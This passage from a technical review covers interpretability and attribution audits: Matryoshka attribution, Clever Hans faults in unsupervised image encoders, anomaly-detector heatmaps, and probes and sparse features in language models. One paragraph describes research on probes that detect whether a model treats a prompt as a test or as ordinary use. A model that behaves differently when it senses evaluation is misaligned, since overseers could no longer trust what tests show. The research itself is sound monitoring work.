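Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same general approach of defining the question exactly and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. This can take a lot of computation. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and an auditor wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect the effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the output never changes faster than the input.

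*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its main assumption is that different models can perform about equally well while relying on different features. A faithful ranking then has to change from one model to the next. An auditor explaining one fixed encoder can accept this, but the ranking may not hold after retraining.

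### Matryoshka attribution and tests on internal components

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, replied to the impossibility theorem with a method that learns its scores from interventions. It attributes a language model's output to internal components, such as attention heads and MLP neurons. Each component $H$ has a score $s_H$. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and computes

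$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the constant $c_k$ makes the sum come out right. A component with $\alpha_H = 1$ works normally, and one with $\alpha_H = 0$ takes its value from a run on a different prompt. Values in between mix the two. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, one set of scores has to work for small and large circuits alike.

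Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution, because the method learns an ordering and is neither complete nor linear. They also see the method as following Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation, since the user defines the task and the method optimises it directly. The reply is sound, but exemption from the theorem doesn't guarantee correct attributions. The scores measure which components preserve the answer under one kind of intervention, and other questions about the same components would need other training objectives.

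On the MIB circuit benchmark, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 45.9% to 343.0%, depending on the model and task. It also significantly outperformed every method that Arora and colleagues tuned themselves, including integrated gradients.

The benchmark score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model, probably because they left out components that reduced the model's preference for that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can rise far above 1 and that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ordering gains about 0.25 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

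The comparison is also partly circular because Matryoshka attribution was trained to increase the logit difference that the benchmark measures, under nearly the same interventions. The gradient methods explained the same difference but were not trained to increase it. Because the benchmark score may not reward small circuits that work well, Arora and colleagues added a second measure, the share of examples in which the circuit still gives the original answer the higher logit, with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, their method largely lost its advantage over integrated gradients, scoring higher for some types of component and slightly lower for others. A version trained more often on small circuits beat integrated gradients on the second measure but scored lower on the benchmark than the original version.

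The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka attribution but ranked MLP blocks differently. Patching one component at a time, which requires no training, gave rankings close to those of Matryoshka attribution. These results suggest that the gradient methods go wrong on the MLP blocks. An auditor who has only gradient scores could therefore start by patching those blocks, which takes only one extra run per block for each prompt.

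## An audit worked through: image models that rely on the wrong features

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Researchers use its name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this fault in encoders trained without task labels. Many later classifiers may share such an encoder's representations.

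In their main case, Kauffmann and colleagues merged two collections of chest X-rays to imitate the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 scans taken at one hospital between 1992 and 2015, all negative because they predate the disease. A GitHub collection gathered from many places supplied 342 positive scans and 193 negative ones.

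With so few positive scans, they used an existing encoder instead of training their own. They chose PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The table shows the results on patients outside the training set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative scans.

| Test scans | Positive | Negative | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
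|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH | 0 | 45 | 100% (negatives only) | 0% |

The 40% false-positive rate comes from only ten errors on 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. But the classifier made no errors on 45 NIH scans, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The classifier could also have reached much of its 88.6% by recognizing where a scan came from, since every positive scan came from GitHub. A rule that calls all GitHub scans positive and all NIH scans negative would reach a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test set without using the lungs. On the GitHub scans alone, the same rule would reach 50%. The classifier did better than that, so it had learned more than the source of a scan. An auditor would need to know about the two sources to make this comparison.

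### Tracing the similarity of two X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues therefore examined the encoder itself. They took the dot product of two scans' representations as the scalar target and used BiLRP, the two-input version of LRP, to attribute it to pairs of image patches. In the pairs of COVID-positive scans they show, the similarity came from text printed on both images. The encoder correctly treated the scans as similar, since both patients had COVID-19, but the lungs contributed little to that similarity.

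The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), whose score can be written in terms of these similarities:

$$w\cdot f(x) + \theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, f(x_i)\cdot f(x) + \theta$$

Here $x_i$ are the training scans, $\theta$ is a constant, and the weight $\alpha_i$ is positive or zero for COVID scans and negative or zero for the others. The score is a weighted sum of the similarities that BiLRP explains, so the classifier can depend on any feature that affects them. But in a standard SVM the weights sum to zero, so text that raised a scan's similarity to every training scan by the same amount would not change the score.

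The text did not cancel here because the two sources had different annotations. When Kauffmann and colleagues ran ordinary LRP on the classifier, printed annotations counted as evidence for COVID-19, and markings in the upper right corner counted as evidence against it. NIH supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training scans, so most negative examples carried NIH's markings. The negative GitHub scans had different markings, which explains why the classifier classified so many of them as positive.

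BiLRP needed neither the source of each scan nor a trained classifier. A two-dimensional map of the representations also grouped the scans by source more than by diagnosis, but only someone who already suspected that the source mattered would think to colour the map by source. A person using BiLRP still has to inspect the pairs and recognise that printed text is irrelevant to the disease.

The X-ray evidence consists of heatmaps that agree with a pattern of errors. Erasing the text from the X-rays and running the model again would test the explanation more directly. Kauffmann and colleagues made this kind of change to photographs of trucks, but not to the X-rays.

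### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

To find out whether other encoders had similar faults, they examined the original CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which, like SimCLR, learns from altered copies of the same picture. They trained linear classifiers on each encoder to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet. For comparison, they used an encoder with the same architecture trained with labels.

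BiLRP showed that the similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner of both. SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to the trucks. In photographs of fish, all three encoders responded to the people holding the fish, CLIP mainly to their faces and the other two to their bodies.

Kauffmann and colleagues then changed the test data so that the logo or the person no longer predicted the class. They added a similar logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they selected the pictures in which an object detector found a person and reweighted the classes so that those with many such pictures did not dominate. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

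| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is strong evidence because only the logo changed. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, while no other encoder lost more than 0.6. CLIP's mistakes also fit the explanation. After the logo was added, 55.1% of its mistakes (about 43 of 78) were pictures of other trucks classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. The supplement's text gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6%, but both published tables give 85.0%.

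The fish accuracies are harder to interpret. SimCLR fell from 82.2% to 78.6% on pictures with people, but it did no better on pictures without them. The encoder trained with labels did worse without people than with them. Only BarlowTwins was clearly less accurate when a person was present.

The pattern of errors is more convincing. With SimCLR and BarlowTwins, more than 70% of the errors on pictures with people came from assigning the fish to one of the six classes whose pictures most often include a person, such as coho and tench. With the encoder trained with labels, the share was 55.4%.

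Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults mainly to how the encoders learn. A person in the centre of a picture appears in most of the random crops that SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match, while text or a face often helps CLIP find the right caption. An auditor therefore can't assume that two encoders tested on the same pictures share a fault.

### Removing the filters that respond to text

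Correcting the encoder itself avoids having to repeat the same correction in every classifier built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Each feature map is the output of one filter across the image.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original trucks | Accuracy with logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
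| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing a single map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 points lost. With five maps removed, as in the main results, the logo made almost no difference. These are test accuracies, so picking the best row would slightly overstate the benefit, but removing ten maps worked just as well. With 20 removed, the logo still had no effect, but the encoder had lost information it needed to recognise trucks.

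The repair may not suit every later task. A classifier that reads road signs, for example, could get worse without these maps. The published results cover only the truck task, so they don't show whether the same repair would reduce the false positives on X-rays.

### A fault that pixel heatmaps barely showed

The choice of input features can matter as much as the choice of target. The same study audited D2Neighbors, an inspection model that flags a product as defective when its photograph differs too much from all photographs of sound products. The model averaged an F1 score of 0.92 across five kinds of product (a score of 1 means no missed defects or false alarms). Pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with weaker scores scattered over the background.

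The model's score depends on squared distances between the photograph $x$ and training photographs $u$. Such a distance can be divided by pixel or by pattern:

$$\|x-u\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i-u_i)^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k\cdot(x-u)\big)^2$$

The vectors $v_k$ are wave patterns that range from coarse to fine. They are at right angles to one another and have length 1, so changing from pixels to patterns only rotates the input space and preserves the total. Dividing the total among the patterns showed that the background scores came mostly from fine detail, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

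To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with software that smooths fine detail. The model then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80, although the pictures had become cleaner. With the new software, blurring every photograph before training and testing raised the score to 0.93.

### What other choices would have shown

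The study did not compare BiLRP with self-similarity, norms or reference directions on the X-rays, so we can only infer what those methods would have shown. A hypothetical encoder with three dimensions illustrates the differences. In one COVID scan, the printed text contributes $(3,0,0)$ to the representation, the diseased lung tissue $(0,1,0)$ and a pacemaker $(0,0,3)$. Other COVID scans have the representation $(3,1,0)$, negative GitHub scans $(3,0,0)$ and NIH scans $(0,0,0)$.

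| Score | Text | Lungs | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to another COVID scan | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-similarity | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Norm | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Classifier with weights (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| COVID scans minus NIH scans, direction (3, 1, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| COVID scans minus negative GitHub scans, direction (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Self-similarity and norms would have shown that the encoder represents the text strongly, which is a useful warning. But they give the pacemaker the same score, even though it doesn't make this scan resemble other COVID scans. An auditor with a single heatmap would not know whether the text or the pacemaker matters for grouping patients. Comparing two scans removes the pacemaker from the heatmap because only one scan has it.

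Explaining the classifier's score would also have revealed the text, as the supplement's LRP heatmaps show for the real classifier. However, the auditor would have needed labels and a finished classifier, and the result would have covered only that classifier.

Two heads on the same language model can rely on largely different features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compared the internal features that explain a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B with those that explain the next token. Removing the features found only for the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those found only for the token changed the prediction every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed 25% of the predicted tokens. These results suggest that an audit of the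 output alone can miss much of what a probe detects.

A direction built from examples that share the artefact can mislead the auditor. With NIH scans as the foil, the direction points mostly towards printed text, even if the auditor calls it "COVID". The heatmap would highlight the text, but the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the encoder associates text with the disease or whether the auditor's own examples created that association. A random foil would hardly help, because only 6% of the study's negative training scans came from GitHub.

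With negative GitHub scans as the foil, the text cancels out and the heatmap shows only the lungs. This direction is better for finding signs of disease, but it would falsely reassure someone auditing the classifier, which still gets three of its four points from text. An auditor could avoid this mistake by also explaining the classifier's own score, or by erasing the text and running the classifier again.

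*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) measures how a shared artefact, prompt layout, affects a direction inside a language model. Researchers usually train probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use by contrasting benchmark questions with user requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then used another model to rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Making requests sound academic without changing their layout had almost no effect.

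When the training data included both layouts in both classes, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This doesn't prove that the new probe detects tests, because a single language model wrote all the rewritten requests and the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style. A heatmap for either probe would need the same caution as one for the "COVID" direction.

### Tracing a language-model probe to words

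Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, audited probes that identify the relation between two named things, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. They had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters fill in missing names in a text, and recorded the contributions of individual attention heads just before the model wrote the second name. A linear probe trained on five examples of each of 16 relations classified the relation with an average F1 score of 66.8% to 72.1%, depending on the model.

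With the attention weights held fixed, let $c_j$ collect token $j$'s contributions to the probe's inputs. The token's score is

$$s_j = \Big(w_{\hat c} - \sum_{c\neq\hat c}\pi_c w_c\Big)\cdot c_j$$

where $w_{\hat c}$ contains the probe's weights for the predicted relation, and $\pi_c$ is the probability of each other relation, rescaled so that these probabilities sum to 1. The direction is the same weighted contrast that appears in the gradient of a class probability.

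At first, the heatmaps seemed to show that the probes used both good and bad evidence. For the relation "crosses", the word "crosses" scored highly, but so did "bridge", which often occurs with that relation without stating it. The probes were also more precise for relations whose examples used similar words. Both observations suggested that the probes might be matching typical vocabulary instead of recognising relations.

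Popovič and Färber checked this by measuring how characteristic each word was of each relation in the probe's training examples. Across the four models, the rank correlation between this measure and the token scores was only 0.095 to 0.115. They then looked for wrong predictions where the correlation was at least 0.30 and characteristic words received at least half of the positive score. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the errors met both conditions, so they concluded that vocabulary was not the main basis of the probes' decisions.

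The count corrects the impression from a few heatmaps, but it doesn't rule out a Clever Hans effect. It covers only wrong predictions, whereas a Clever Hans model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The thresholds are also strict, and 47.5% to 49.1% of all positive score fell on characteristic words. A better test would be to replace "bridge" with a less typical word in correctly classified texts while keeping the relation the same.

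In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested sparse features by changing the input text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from general web text. Earlier studies had interpreted such features as representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

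These percentages include small effects and count each feature by the insertion method that affected it most. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, defined as a rise in average activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even so, many of the activations are explained by phrases typical of reasoning rather than by reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues then used a language model to look for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed the insertion test. It wrote texts without reasoning that might activate a feature, and paraphrased reasoning in ways that might not. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were demanding, because the language model had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples and also made the final judgement. The result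 applies only to single features, so the models may still represent reasoning across many features. The insertion test is easier for auditors to adopt, since selecting and testing 100 features took about an hour on one graphics processor.
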